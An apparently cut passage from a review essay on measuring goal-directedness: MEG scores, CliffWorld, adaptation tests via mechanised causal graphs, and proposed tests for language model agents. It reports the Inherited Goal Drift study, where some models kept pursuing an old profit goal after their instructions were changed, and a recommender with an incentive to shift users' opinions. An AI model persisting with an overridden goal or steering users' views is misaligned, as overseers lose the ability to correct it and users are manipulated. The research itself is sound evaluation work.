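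where U_t is the utility received at that step, s′ is the next state and the sum runs over the actions available there. For positive β, the second term is slightly more than the value of the best next action, and the excess is larger when several next actions are about equally good. These Q values then replace the expected utilities in the formula for the model policy.

The remaining task is to find the best β. The algorithm starts with some value and repeatedly changes it by a multiple of

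(expected utility of the observed policy) − (expected utility of the model policy)

Suppose the search for the fallible mouse starts at β = 0 and uses a multiple of 1. The first gap is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, so β rises to 0.6. The model mouse then earns 0.54, so the next step takes β to about 0.66, and further steps bring it towards ln 2, or about 0.69. The search cannot get stuck at a false peak, because the quality of the predictions is a concave function of β. For a perfect mouse, β grows without limit, but the score approaches 0.69.

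If the goal is unknown, the algorithm adjusts the utility function at the same time. MacDermott and colleagues represent this function with a small neural network that assigns a number to each state. The search for a utility function can stop at a local optimum, so the result is only a lower bound on the true score.

### CliffWorld

They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. The goal square gives a reward of +10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one extra square up, so moving along the row just below the cliff is risky.

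In one experiment, the best policy was modified to choose a random action with probability ε. The score for the real reward fell from 2.4 at ε = 0.1 to 0.20 at ε = 0.5, and to almost zero at higher values. The score for the fitted utility function fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and then to 0.09 at ε = 0.9. Both declines are expected, since more random behaviour is less predictable from any goal.

The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is more surprising. The policy with ε = 0.1 still takes the best action at least nine times out of ten, and the fitted utility function predicts it well. The real reward hardly predicts it at all, although the same reward gives a fully optimal policy a score of 37.8. The kind of error probably explains this. The random actions are as likely to lead towards the cliff as anywhere else, while the model policies rarely make mistakes that lose so much utility. A few falls lose so much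 that a far more random policy could do equally well if it kept away from the cliff. A low score for a known goal can therefore mean that the system's errors differ from those the model predicts.

In the other experiment, every policy was optimal, but the goal region grew from one square to four.

| Goal squares | Score for the real reward | Score for the fitted utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
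| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that the score for the real reward falls as the task gets easier, because more policies then do well and success is weaker evidence of a goal. This is roughly right, though the score rises again at four squares. The model that best predicts an optimal policy chooses at random among equally good moves, so the score drops when more moves tie. MEG thus depends on how demanding a goal is as well as how strongly the system pursues it, so a system that pursues an easy goal perfectly can score lower than one that pursues a hard goal imperfectly.

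The fitted scores stay high because the optimal policy always heads for the same nearby goal squares, even when other squares are also goals. A utility function that rewards only those nearby squares predicts the policy's path better than the real reward does. With a single goal square, the fitted score should be at least 37.8 if the network can represent the real reward. It averaged 34.3, which shows that the search doesn't always find the highest score.

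### Goals drawn at random

Xu and Rivera's alternative, in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, needs no candidate goal. An earlier post on the same work, *Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments*, starts from the fact that every policy is optimal for some reward function, but some policies are optimal for many more than others. The measure is the ratio of two probabilities. The first is the probability of getting the policy by drawing a reward function at random and then taking an optimal or nearly optimal policy for it. This is divided by the probability of getting the policy by drawing one at random. For example, suppose an agent can stay or move in each of two rooms, and each room has a random reward. If room A has the higher reward, the best policy is to stay in A and leave B. If room B has the higher reward, the best policy is the reverse. Each of these two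 policies comes up half the time when rewards are drawn at random, but only a quarter of the time when policies are, so each has a ratio of 2. Always staying and always moving are never optimal, so their ratio is 0. To favour simple goals, Xu and Rivera also draw sparse reward functions, which give a reward in only a few places.

In larger problems nobody can count the reward functions, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict how a policy was generated and calculate the ratio from its output. In 10,000 small random environments, the most useful feature for the classifier was how often a policy stayed in the same state, which optimal policies did less. A harder trial used a game in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, but the ratings stayed about the same. They call the results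 of these trials inconclusive and suspect that the classifiers had learned to detect staying in place rather than goal-directedness.

Xu and Rivera also trained classifiers on the internal activations of language models to distinguish models trained on a few words of each text from models trained on every word. Rajcic and Søgaard object to looking for goals inside a system because different systems, or different parts of one system, may pursue the same goal by different internal means. They also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the system, as when a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow is in fact searching for cheese. To illustrate the first problem, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. The experiment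 shows that raw weights can be hard to interpret, but it does not closely test Xu and Rivera's method, which used activations and tried to detect a style of training rather than a particular task.

### What the analyst has to choose

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables. If a policy aims at something the analyst did not include, its score may be misleadingly low. A trivial goal can also score highly, even when the analyst leaves out the system's own actions. The chain-pulling machine still gets the highest possible score for moving the chain. Similarly, an analyst would learn little by scoring a language model on the text it outputs.

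The score also depends on which moves the analyst lists as possible. A puck that slides straight towards a balloon gets the highest possible score if she lists four moves at each step, because MEG compares the goal only with guessing, not with a rule such as "keep going". If she lists only the move that the puck can make, the highest possible score is ln 1, which is 0. MEG is worse in this respect than the test for agents and devices, which includes mechanical rules among the possible explanations.

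Even splitting one option into two changes the score. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the formula for the model policy from axioms about how an agent should choose. Under the central axiom, how much more often an agent takes one action than another depends only on the difference in their values, whatever else is available. Pitis notes that this axiom fails when actions are similar or redundant. If an analyst lists walking left and hopping left as separate moves, the model mouse has two ways to go left and only one to go right, so it becomes better at finding cheese on the left. The fallible mouse's score rises from 0.19 to 0.21, though it succeeds no more often than before.

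MEG is also limited to describing behaviour in the situations that the system actually meets. For example, two mice might enter a building with cheese in both wings, where both would walk straight to the cheese in the left wing but wander at random in the right one. If one turns left at the entrance and the other turns right, the first gets a high score and the second a score near 0, although their policies differ only in that turn. Conversely, the toy car that plays back a recorded route gets a high score as long as the balloon stays where it was, but would lose most of it if the balloon's position varied from run to run.

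Computing MEG also requires access to the environment, because the analyst has to be able to run other policies and see what utility they would achieve. She doesn't need a causal diagram, but a recording of the system is not enough. In large environments, the calculation may be impractical even with full access.

### No cheese, and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard test the definition on extreme cases. In one, the mouse is on the grid but there is no cheese. All strategies are then equally good, so even wandering at random is an optimal way to pursue cheese. They conclude that, under the unqualified definition, any system is goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

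The zero-influence result answers this, as it does for their stone that craves cheese but cannot move. All policies do equally well, so the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available in this case, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed towards the cheese and does not show that the mouse has no such goal. They are right that a zero does not rule out the goal, since a mouse that ignores cheese in front of it and a mouse that has no cheese to pursue both score 0. But MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as evidence and say themselves that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. An analyst can tell the two zeros apart by also reporting the highest score any policy could have achieved, which is 0.69 when there is cheese on the short track and 0 when there is none.

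In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard are less sure that the zero-influence result covers this case, because one could model the mouse's choices as leading to different states with the same utility. MacDermott and colleagues state the result for cases where no causal path leads from the decision to the utility, and here there may be one. But their proof requires only that all policies have the same expected utility, which is still true, so the score is 0 under either model. It becomes positive only if the analyst also cares about something the mouse can influence, such as how soon it reaches the hole.

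### Which cheese?

The zero-influence result does not help answer Rajcic and Søgaard's questions about how specific a goal is. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece. It may want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it now and eat it later. It may want the protein, or just to stop being hungry. They also ask whether cream cheese would do, and whether legally owning the cheese would count as obtaining it. We can make almost any goal more specific by adding a condition, as when a tennis player wants to win within a certain time.

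Experiments can answer some of these questions. Two descriptions of a goal can get different scores if the environment allows one to be met without the other, so an analyst can offer the mouse fresh cheese beside the original piece, or the cheese's protein alone. But every experiment leaves some distinction untested, and goals that coincide in every run get the same score.

In CliffWorld, MacDermott and colleagues computed the last policy in the table to be optimal for a reward region of four squares. That reward scored 18.9, while a fitted utility function scored 35.4, apparently because the fitted function rewarded only the squares that the policy visited. This narrower goal predicts more of the path, including how the policy happened to choose among equally good moves, but it is not the goal that the policy was computed to optimise. The highest-scoring goal is therefore not always the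 one for which a system was built or trained, and the risk of a mismatch seems greatest when the class of utility functions is flexible.

### Two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard's last case has two mice that can both smell the cheese, see each other's moves and choose at the same time. Each decision depends on the other, so the diagram contains a loop, and the probability of a course of events is no longer a product with one factor for each variable. Game theorists approach such problems by looking for combinations of strategies in which neither mouse would gain by changing only its own. But the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and the analyst has to assume whether the mice are cooperating or competing.

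The analyst can often avoid the loop. If each mouse reacts to what the other did a moment earlier, she can give each moment its own variables, so that all the arrows point forwards in time. She can then treat the second mouse's policy as part of the first mouse's surroundings and calculate MEG as before.

This fails when the second mouse adapts to the first mouse's strategy, not just its moves. In Rajcic and Søgaard's example, one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese and must work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To calculate MEG, the analyst has to know how well the first mouse would do under other policies, which depends on how the second mouse would come to interpret them. If the analyst holds the second mouse's policy fixed, the score describes the first mouse only against that particular opponent. That may be enough for a short experiment, but it is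 a serious limitation for systems that regularly bargain or compete with people.

### What the number measures

Rajcic and Søgaard cite these cases to deny that goal-directedness scores are objective, but they accept that the scores can be useful if researchers state the model's assumptions openly and use it only in suitable settings. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, treats the same dependence on assumptions as a strength, because a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and anyone can see which candidate objectives it is relative to.

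But analysts who agree on an explicit model can still all be wrong. If none of them thought to include the two lamps in their model of the trained mouse, they would all report 0, even though the mouse never makes a mistake.

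## Would the system act differently if its actions had different effects?

An animal heading for a balloon would change course if someone moved the balloon, but the toy car with its recorded route would not. In *Discovering Agents*, published as a journal article in 2023, Kenton and colleagues use this difference to define an agent as a system whose policy would change if its actions affected the world differently. They call this counterfactual adaptation and recommend it as a test of whether a system is trying to influence something or influences it only incidentally.

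The rock that blocks a pipe by accident is not an agent in this sense, because in a wider pipe it would stay the same size and let the water past. A firm that sets prices is different. Suppose it sells 100 − 10 × price units, and each unit costs nothing to make. Its best price is 5, which earns 250. If customers became half as sensitive to price, it would sell 100 − 5 × price units, and its best price would be 10, which earns 500. A firm that noticed the change would raise its price. A vending machine with a fixed price of 5 would also earn 250 before the change, but afterwards it would still charge 5 and earn only 375.

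The definition also excludes the ball in the bowl. If someone digs a pit halfway down the side, the ball rolls into the pit and stays there, although a detour would have taken it to the bottom. The ball's direction depends only on the slope under it, not on where that slope leads.

### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. Its new position is X. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and the mouse cannot tell which before it moves. The utility U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The expected utilities are

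right: 0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.1 = 0.70
left: 0.25 · 0.9 + 0.75 · 0.1 = 0.30

An experimenter can change where the cheese usually is, or tilt the ice so that the mouse usually slips to the side it did not choose.

| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Going right | Going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
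| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse pursuing the cheese should go left after either change alone, and right after both. A mouse that just favours the right would do badly in the second and third rows. One that ignores the ice and heads for the side where the cheese usually is would do badly in the last two.

The changes have to be large enough to alter which action is best. If p is the chance that the mouse ends up on the side it chooses and q is the chance that the cheese is on the right, going right raises its chance of getting the cheese by (2p − 1)(2q − 1) compared with going left. With q = 0.9, lowering p from 0.75 to 0.6 cuts this advantage from 0.40 to 0.16 but doesn't reverse it. An ideal mouse would keep going right, so an experimenter who tried only small changes could mistake it for something as unresponsive as the rock.

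### Giving the rules their own variables

In the causal diagram of this example, arrows run from D to X and from X to U. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each of the three, representing how that variable depends on its causes. M_X, the mechanism variable for X, is how the ice behaves. M_U is where the cheese usually is, and M_D is the mouse's policy. The enlarged diagram is a mechanised causal graph.

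Researchers who study causes usually assume that mechanisms do not affect one another. For example, the law that relates air temperature to altitude is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. The mouse's policy breaks this assumption because it changes when the ice or the cheese's location changes. The graph therefore has arrows from M_X and M_U to M_D. These run opposite to the arrows from D to X to U, because the mouse's choice depends on the effects it would have.

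But an effect can't come before its cause. Kenton and colleagues explain where such arrows come from using the example of a program that repeatedly chooses between slot machines. The machines' payout rule affects the reward in the first round, and that reward affects the program's policy in the second. If the analyst leaves the first round out of the diagram, it shows an arrow from the payout rule to the policy.

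An analyst can also use mechanism variables to separate changes a system can adapt to from changes it cannot. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), Hammond, Fox and colleagues distinguish pre-policy interventions, which come before the system settles on its policy, from post-policy interventions, which come after. Suppose the mouse has learned to go right, and on a single run the experimenter secretly puts the cheese on the left. The mouse will probably miss it, but this isn't evidence that the mouse lacks a goal, because it had no chance to learn that the cheese had moved. To test for adaptation, the experimenter has to change M_U, the usual place of the cheese, and give the mouse a chance to respond.

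Game theorists use mechanised graphs too, but they usually start by assuming that the players are rational. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024), the arrows into a player's decision rule reflect assumptions about how players choose, often that each plays a best response to the others. Kenton and colleagues instead want to find the arrows by experiment and use them to infer which variables are decisions.

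### From experiments to a diagram

The first algorithm recovers the graph by changing one variable at a time, holding all the others fixed, and checking whether a second variable responds. To test for an arrow from the ice to the policy, the experimenter fixes the chance that the cheese is on the right at nine in ten, tilts the ice and sees whether the mouse's policy changes. She has to repeat the test with the other variables at different values, because the policy may respond only at some of them. For example, if the cheese were equally likely to be on either side, even an ideal mouse would have no reason to respond to the ice.

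This is a lot of work, since even three variables and their mechanisms make 30 ordered pairs. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of variables, and Zachary Kenton guessed, in the discussion below his and his colleagues' summary of the paper, that the running time does too. But the running time grows faster, because the algorithm as written also goes through every combination of values of the remaining variables, and each extra two-valued variable doubles the number of combinations.

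An arrow into the policy does not show what the mouse is after, so the experimenter cuts links in the diagram to find out. Suppose she gives the mouse cheese in half of all runs, wherever it ends up. Its position then no longer affects whether it gets cheese, so it should stop responding to the ice, which would show that position was only a means to getting cheese. The utility U has no effects in the diagram, so there are no links from it to cut. Kenton and colleagues call the arrow from M_U to M_D terminal, which roughly means that the mouse values U for its own sake.

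The experimenter also has to check that the policy responds because of the choice's effects. Suppose a toy car is wired to the switch that moves the cheese, so that it always turns towards the right square. If she lifts its wheels off the floor, turning has no effect, but the car still turns whenever she uses the switch. A mouse should stop responding to where the cheese is if its choices make no difference. The car fails the test because an arrow counts as terminal only if the response disappears when the choice has no effect.

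The second algorithm turns the graph into a CID. It labels a variable a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. For the mouse, the algorithm labels D a decision and U a utility, and leaves X as an ordinary variable.

Cutting links can also show whether the mouse's goal is to get the cheese or to be full tonight, which MEG can't distinguish because it gives both goals the same score. An experimenter could feed the mouse until it was full every evening, whatever had happened on the track. If the mouse cared only about being full, it should stop adapting to where the cheese is once it has learned that it will be fed anyway.

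### What the theorems guarantee

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the correct diagram if five assumptions hold:

- Each agent's decisions can affect something it values, its decisions are all linked through what it values, and no two agents share a utility.
- Agents choose optimally, whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms.
- When several policies are equally good, an agent always picks the same one.
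- Terminal arrows enter only the mechanisms of decisions.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes by any fixed rule she likes.

By two further theorems, an analyst can convert the diagram into the mechanised graph and back, or the graph into the diagram and back, without loss, provided that only the mechanisms of decisions respond to other mechanisms.

The main theorem assumes a world that contains perfectly rational agents, and guarantees that the method will find them. It does not show that everything the method labels a decision is one. Kenton and colleagues say that under weaker conditions, which don't require perfect rationality, the method still finds any decision whose policy responds to the available changes, but may also report decisions that aren't there.

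The assumption about ties is demanding. A mouse behind glass may keep scrabbling towards the cheese even though this gets it nowhere. Because it would still respond to the cheese when its actions had no effect on whether it got any, the method would treat it like the wired toy car.

Kenton and colleagues give two examples that break the first assumption. In one, a robot helps a human and has to infer from the human's choices what the human wants. The robot and the human have the same utility, so the method merges them into a single agent. In the other, the first agent's choice affects only the second agent's utility, and the second agent's choice affects the first agent's utility. A parent who withholds sweets until a child tidies up is roughly in the first agent's position. The sweets matter only to the child, and the parent gets a tidy room only because the child expects the parent to stick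 to the policy. The method would label the parent's decision an ordinary event. Threats and promises often work this way, so this is a serious gap for anyone looking for agents that influence people.

### A recommender that seemed safe

Researchers can use the method to check diagrams they have drawn by hand. A program that recommends content and is rewarded for clicks may push people towards extreme views, because that makes their clicks easier to predict. In 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed instead rewarding the program for the clicks that a model of the user predicts from the user's opinions before the recommendation. Their diagram had an arrow from the recommendation to the user's later opinions, but none from those opinions to the reward, so they concluded that the program had no incentive to change anyone's opinions.

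Kenton and colleagues considered what would happen if people started to react differently to a program's recommendations. The program's reward depends on the predictions of a user model, which developers usually train on past clicks. The new reactions would therefore change the predictions and the reward, and the program would learn a different policy. In the mechanised graph, a path leads from the way people's opinions respond to recommendations, through the mechanism of the reward, to the policy. Kenton and colleagues interpret this path as goal-directed influence on opinions.

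Everitt's group had probably imagined a user model built by another procedure, in which case the original conclusion may still hold. But the original diagram looks the same whichever procedure is used. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such diagrams reliably show incentives only if no mechanism other than a decision's responds to other mechanisms. Their correction shows that the policy would respond to the way people's opinions change, but not whether the program would make those opinions more extreme.

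### Thermostats and their makers

Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder. Since the thermostat does not adapt, it is not an agent under the definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same verdict about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards. Once training ends and its policy is frozen, such a program no longer adapts, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

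They see this as an insight rather than a flaw, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. But it changes what is being measured, because the result then depends on history as well as on what the rock does now. If a plumber had cut the rock to fit the pipe, the rock and the plumber together would pass the test, while an identical rock that had fallen into place would still fail. It matters a great deal to someone living with the altered heater whether the designers are still around to correct the thermostat.

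Ryan Carey, who also works on causal models of incentives, asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant fights for its nest because it represents a desire to save the queen. Everitt replied in the discussion of Kenton and colleagues' summary that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it gets its agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers. He wanted a separate category of "proper agents" for systems that are agentic in themselves. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but ants probably would not.

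The answer can also be a matter of degree, based on how long adaptation takes. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, use Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. A person can put on a coat as soon as they notice the cold, while a species may take many generations to grow warmer fur. On this view, the thermostat and the reflex belong to processes that adapt very slowly, and the analyst should report the timescale along with the verdict.

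### Does the mouse have to know?

The mouse can adapt to a change in the ice only if it somehow finds out about the change, and Kenton and colleagues often say that an agent must be "aware" of it. If an experimenter first had to establish that the mouse believed the ice was different, the test would presuppose an inner state.

They solve this with repeated trials. The experimenter puts the mouse on the ice repeatedly and lets it change its policy only between runs. A change to a mechanism stays in place for every run. Once the mouse's behaviour has settled, she estimates its policy from a large number of runs (strictly, an infinite number). A change to an ordinary variable affects just one run, after the behaviour has settled. She can describe all of this in terms of what the mouse has been exposed to and what it now does, without mentioning belief.

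A very simple mouse can pass this version of the test. Suppose it repeats its last choice if it got the cheese and switches if it didn't. On the original ice, it switches after 30 per cent of its runs to the right and 70 per cent of its runs to the left, so in the long run it goes right 70 per cent of the time. If the experimenter moves the cheese's usual place to the left, that figure falls to 30 per cent. If she makes the mouse's choices irrelevant, it goes each way half the time, wherever the cheese usually is. The mouse therefore adapts because of the consequences of its choices, although it retains nothing between runs except its last move and the result.

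The reply therefore removes belief from the test, but repeated trials with the cheese present let a habit adjust to the change. Devaluation experiments withhold the reward to prevent this. A mouse's failure is also hard to interpret, since the mouse may be indifferent to cheese or just slow to learn.

In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) adopt the idea of adaptation but also require that a system be able to represent how its actions relate to outcomes. The mouse with the simple rule would presumably fail this condition or score very low on it. But someone who observed only the mouse's choices could not check this directly.

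Adapting well to many changes is harder than adapting somewhat to one. Suppose someone has to decide whether to take an umbrella, and scores 1 for having it in the rain or leaving it at home on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. An experimenter who does not know the chance of rain, r, announces that she will make it rain with probability m and otherwise leave the weather alone. The person should take the umbrella when

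m + (1 − m) · r > 1/2

If the person switches at m = 0.375, then r is 0.2, so the experimenter has learned a fact about the weather from the person's choices.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a general version. If an agent chooses optimally under a sufficiently large set of such changes, then for almost all environments an observer who knows its utility function can reconstruct the causal graph of everything that affects the utility, along with the probabilities. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt conclude that the agent must have learned a causal model. Their proof covers only decisions that do not affect the utility by changing the environment. It therefore applies to the choice to take an umbrella, which has no effect on the rain,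 but not to the mouse's choice, which affects where the mouse ends up.

### How well does it adapt?

The algorithms can detect whether a system adapts, but not how well. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott and colleagues suggest also assessing how quickly it adapts, how much performance it loses after a change, which changes in the environment it can cope with, and which new goals it can take on.

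The loss is easy to calculate on the ice. After the cheese moves to the left, a mouse can get it in at most 70 per cent of runs. A mouse that goes left 80 per cent of the time gets it in 62 per cent, the mouse that repeats successes and switches after failures gets it in 58 per cent, and one that keeps going right gets it in 30 per cent. Like MEG, these figures do not separate motivation from ability.

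MEG gives a graded score, but only for the situations a system actually meets. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that rerunning MEG after interventions might fix this, but leave the extension to future work. Interventions seem to complement MEG because only a real goal, not one that fitted by accident, should keep predicting behaviour after the experimenter changes the environment.

### Which variables are mechanisms?

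MacDermott and colleagues also make the more basic objection that the definition relies on a division between ordinary variables and mechanisms but gives no rule for telling them apart. In their example, a mouse perceives where the cheese is and goes there. Whether the same behaviour makes the mouse an agent depends on how the analyst classifies the cheese's position. If she treats it as an ordinary variable, the mouse follows one fixed policy, "go to the cheese", and the algorithms find no agent. If she treats it as the mechanism that determines what each move achieves, the mouse adapts its policy and counts as an agent.

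When Carey raised a similar problem, Everitt answered that repetition separates ordinary variables from mechanisms. In a repeated game, ordinary variables take a new value in each round, while mechanisms are the rules that stay the same. This works for the mouse on the ice, as long as it learns slowly. But Roman Leventov pointed out in response to Kenton and colleagues' post that people can change their policy after a single event. Someone who slips once may walk differently for the rest of the day, in which case an ordinary event has changed a mechanism. Leventov also objected that a mechanism nobody can intervene on may exist only in the modeller's imagination.

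Even when the division is clear, a variable's label depends on what else the analyst includes in the diagram. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer reads correctly. If the diagram includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and the correct reading is a utility. If the analyst leaves out only the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if she leaves out only the reading, it becomes the utility. All three diagrams are reasonable, because the designer chose the blueprint to get a thermometer and wanted the thermometer for its correct readings. Kenton expects, without offering a proof, that such choices usually won't change whether there is an agent at all, though they may change how many there are.

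Carey concluded that the definition does more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to show how to identify them. Everitt partly agreed. In the discussion of Kenton and colleagues' post, he said that no algorithm could yet list all the agents in an environment, and that the experiment was valuable because someone could in principle run it. This is a fair defence, since the definition makes clear what evidence would settle a dispute about whether a recommender or a thermostat is an agent. But using the definition to measure goal-directedness requires an experimenter who can change the relevant mechanisms and wait for the system to respond.

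### Detecting agents by watching

In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) try to do without such interventions. They start with a program that has learned to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid, and use what it has learned as a first guess about how agents behave. A second program, built from this guess, then observes another agent that has learned to reach the lower left edge, alongside a decoy that moves at random. It is built on the assumption that an agent is choosing among actions like those already learned, and it adjusts its estimate of what that agent values until its predictions fit the observed behaviour.

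Kuhn and colleagues tested what the watching program had learned by letting it play the edge game itself. Over five runs, it was doing far better than a random walk after 35 episodes, and nearly as well as the agent it had watched. They infer that the program had distinguished the agent from the decoy.

A random walk is easy to tell from an agent, because no goal predicts it well. A decoy that replayed a recorded route, as the toy car does, would be much harder to distinguish. Kuhn and colleagues present their result as a demonstration of feasibility and have not yet tested the method with several real agents or with agents that change their policies.

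## Which of these measures work on language model agents?

Researchers have mostly tested the formal measures on small grids, where an analyst can list every move. A language model agent acts by writing text, which a surrounding program turns into commands to do things like run a file or buy shares. The number of possible texts is practically unlimited, and the model's weights usually stay fixed while it works. In other ways, the agent is easier to study than a rat, because a tester can tell it what to pursue, make as many copies as she likes and start every copy in the same situation.

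### Scoring effects instead of text

We learn little by applying MEG to a model's own words, because some utility function over text will fit whatever the model writes. Treating each word fragment as a separate option also causes problems. If a language model chooses from a fixed list of 100,000 fragments, the highest possible score for a single choice is ln 100,000, or about 11.5. An agent that picked fragments at random would almost never write a valid command, so any agent that does write valid commands would beat guessing by an enormous margin for almost any goal that requires them.

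It makes more sense to treat the commands as decisions and to look for goals in what they change, such as files on a disk, the state of a database or the score in a game. For an agent that repairs programs, the target could be passing the program's tests. The analyst can use a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of a computer system that she can reset after each run, to run the other policies that MEG requires. She can't reset what an agent has already done outside the sandbox, such as emailing a customer.

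Suppose an agent runs an investment fund for ten quarters, with instructions to keep the carbon emissions of its shares low. Each quarter it puts the whole budget into either clean shares or profitable ones, and it chooses the clean ones with probability 0.9. Its MEG for low emissions is

10 · (0.693 − 0.325) = 3.68

out of a possible 6.93. An agent that chose the profitable shares with probability 0.9 would get the same score, but with a negative β. Unless the analyst reports the sign of β along with the score, nobody can tell the agent that follows its instructions from the one that does the opposite.

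MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG only in CliffWorld, so it is unclear how well the calculation would work for an agent with hundreds of possible commands.

### Telling the agent that the rules have changed

Frozen weights are a problem for the counterfactual adaptation test, because a trained program with a fixed policy usually fails it by itself. But Kenton and colleagues consider humans easy to test because an experimenter can tell them in plain language that their actions now have different effects, and she can tell a language model the same thing. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott and colleagues suggest that language models belong at the highest of Dennett's levels of adaptation, with creatures that learn from others, partly because people can teach them things in the prompt.

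The verdict then depends on whether the analyst defines the policy as the rule that leads from the whole conversation so far to the next command, or as the agent's way of working at a given stage of the job. Nothing in the conversation can change the rule, but a message or a surprising result can change the way of working. This is the old difficulty of separating ordinary variables from mechanisms. Defining the policy as the way of working is more useful to a user who wants to know whether an agent will change its approach halfway through a job.

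A test could give an agent the task of keeping a website fast by adding either memory or processors. At first only memory helps. The experimenter then changes the software so that only processors help for the rest of the run. Some copies of the agent get a message describing the change, while others have to discover it from their own speed measurements. An agent that pursues speed should switch to processors in both cases.

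The agent might also switch just because the message mentioned processors, like the toy car wired to the switch that moves the cheese. To rule this out, the experimenter gives other copies a message that mentions processors but explains that they still make no difference. She also needs to test copies while another program keeps the site fast whatever they do, and these should stop responding to the change. Most capable agents would probably pass when told what had changed. Copies that have to discover the change themselves provide better evidence of adaptation, though they could fail because they investigated badly rather than because they did not care about speed.

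*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test that changed the agent's assigned goal instead of the effects of its actions. Each model ran a simulated investment fund for 15 steps with instructions to maximise profit. The experimenters then changed the goal in the original instructions to minimising emissions, without announcing the edit in a new message, and let the same model continue for ten more steps. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to, although the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before acting was good at switching.

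The models almost always followed one of the two goals completely, so even those that failed to switch were strongly goal-directed towards the old goal. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether these models had overlooked the edit or chosen to keep pursuing the old goal. The test is closer to Flint's retargetability than to Kenton and colleagues' adaptation, since it shows whether behaviour changes with the instructions, not with the consequences of actions.

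### Disturbance and devaluation

Disturbance tests are easy to apply to language model agents. A tester can delete a file the agent has written or disconnect one of its tools, and see whether the agent repairs the damage or finds another way to complete the task. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, the agent had to build a tower from 15 simulated blocks, which collapsed when it reached a certain height. The agent could then start again or give up. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also disturbs its agent's surroundings, in a grid world.

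Weaker language models sometimes get stuck in a loop, repeating a command because they have just written it, which can look like persistence. Everitt and colleagues ran into this when they counted how often models measured a block, and they used the median instead of the mean to limit the effect. The count alone doesn't show whether a model that measures one block fifty times is being careful or is stuck.

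In a devaluation test, an outcome that the agent has been working for loses its value. Suppose one of an agent's several jobs is to write a daily sales summary for a manager. After twenty summaries, the agent gets a message that the manager has left and nobody reads the summaries any more. The tester gives no further feedback, as in the rat experiments, and checks whether the agent keeps writing them. In a contingency degradation test, the summaries stay valuable, but another program now produces them whether or not the agent does. The tester can also vary how many summaries the agent writes before the change, to find out whether a longer run makes it slower to stop.

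Psychologists also use a two-step task to separate habit from planning, and *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses data from people who performed it. A participant first chooses between two symbols, A and B. Each symbol usually leads to its own second stage but sometimes leads to the other's, and a further choice there may pay out money. Suppose A leads to B's usual stage and the participant wins. Someone who repeats whatever was rewarded will choose A again, while someone who uses their knowledge of where the symbols lead will choose B, because it reaches the winning stage more often. A tester could offer a language model the same choices but should disguise them, because the model's training data probably includes descriptions of the experiment.

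### Separating effort from ability

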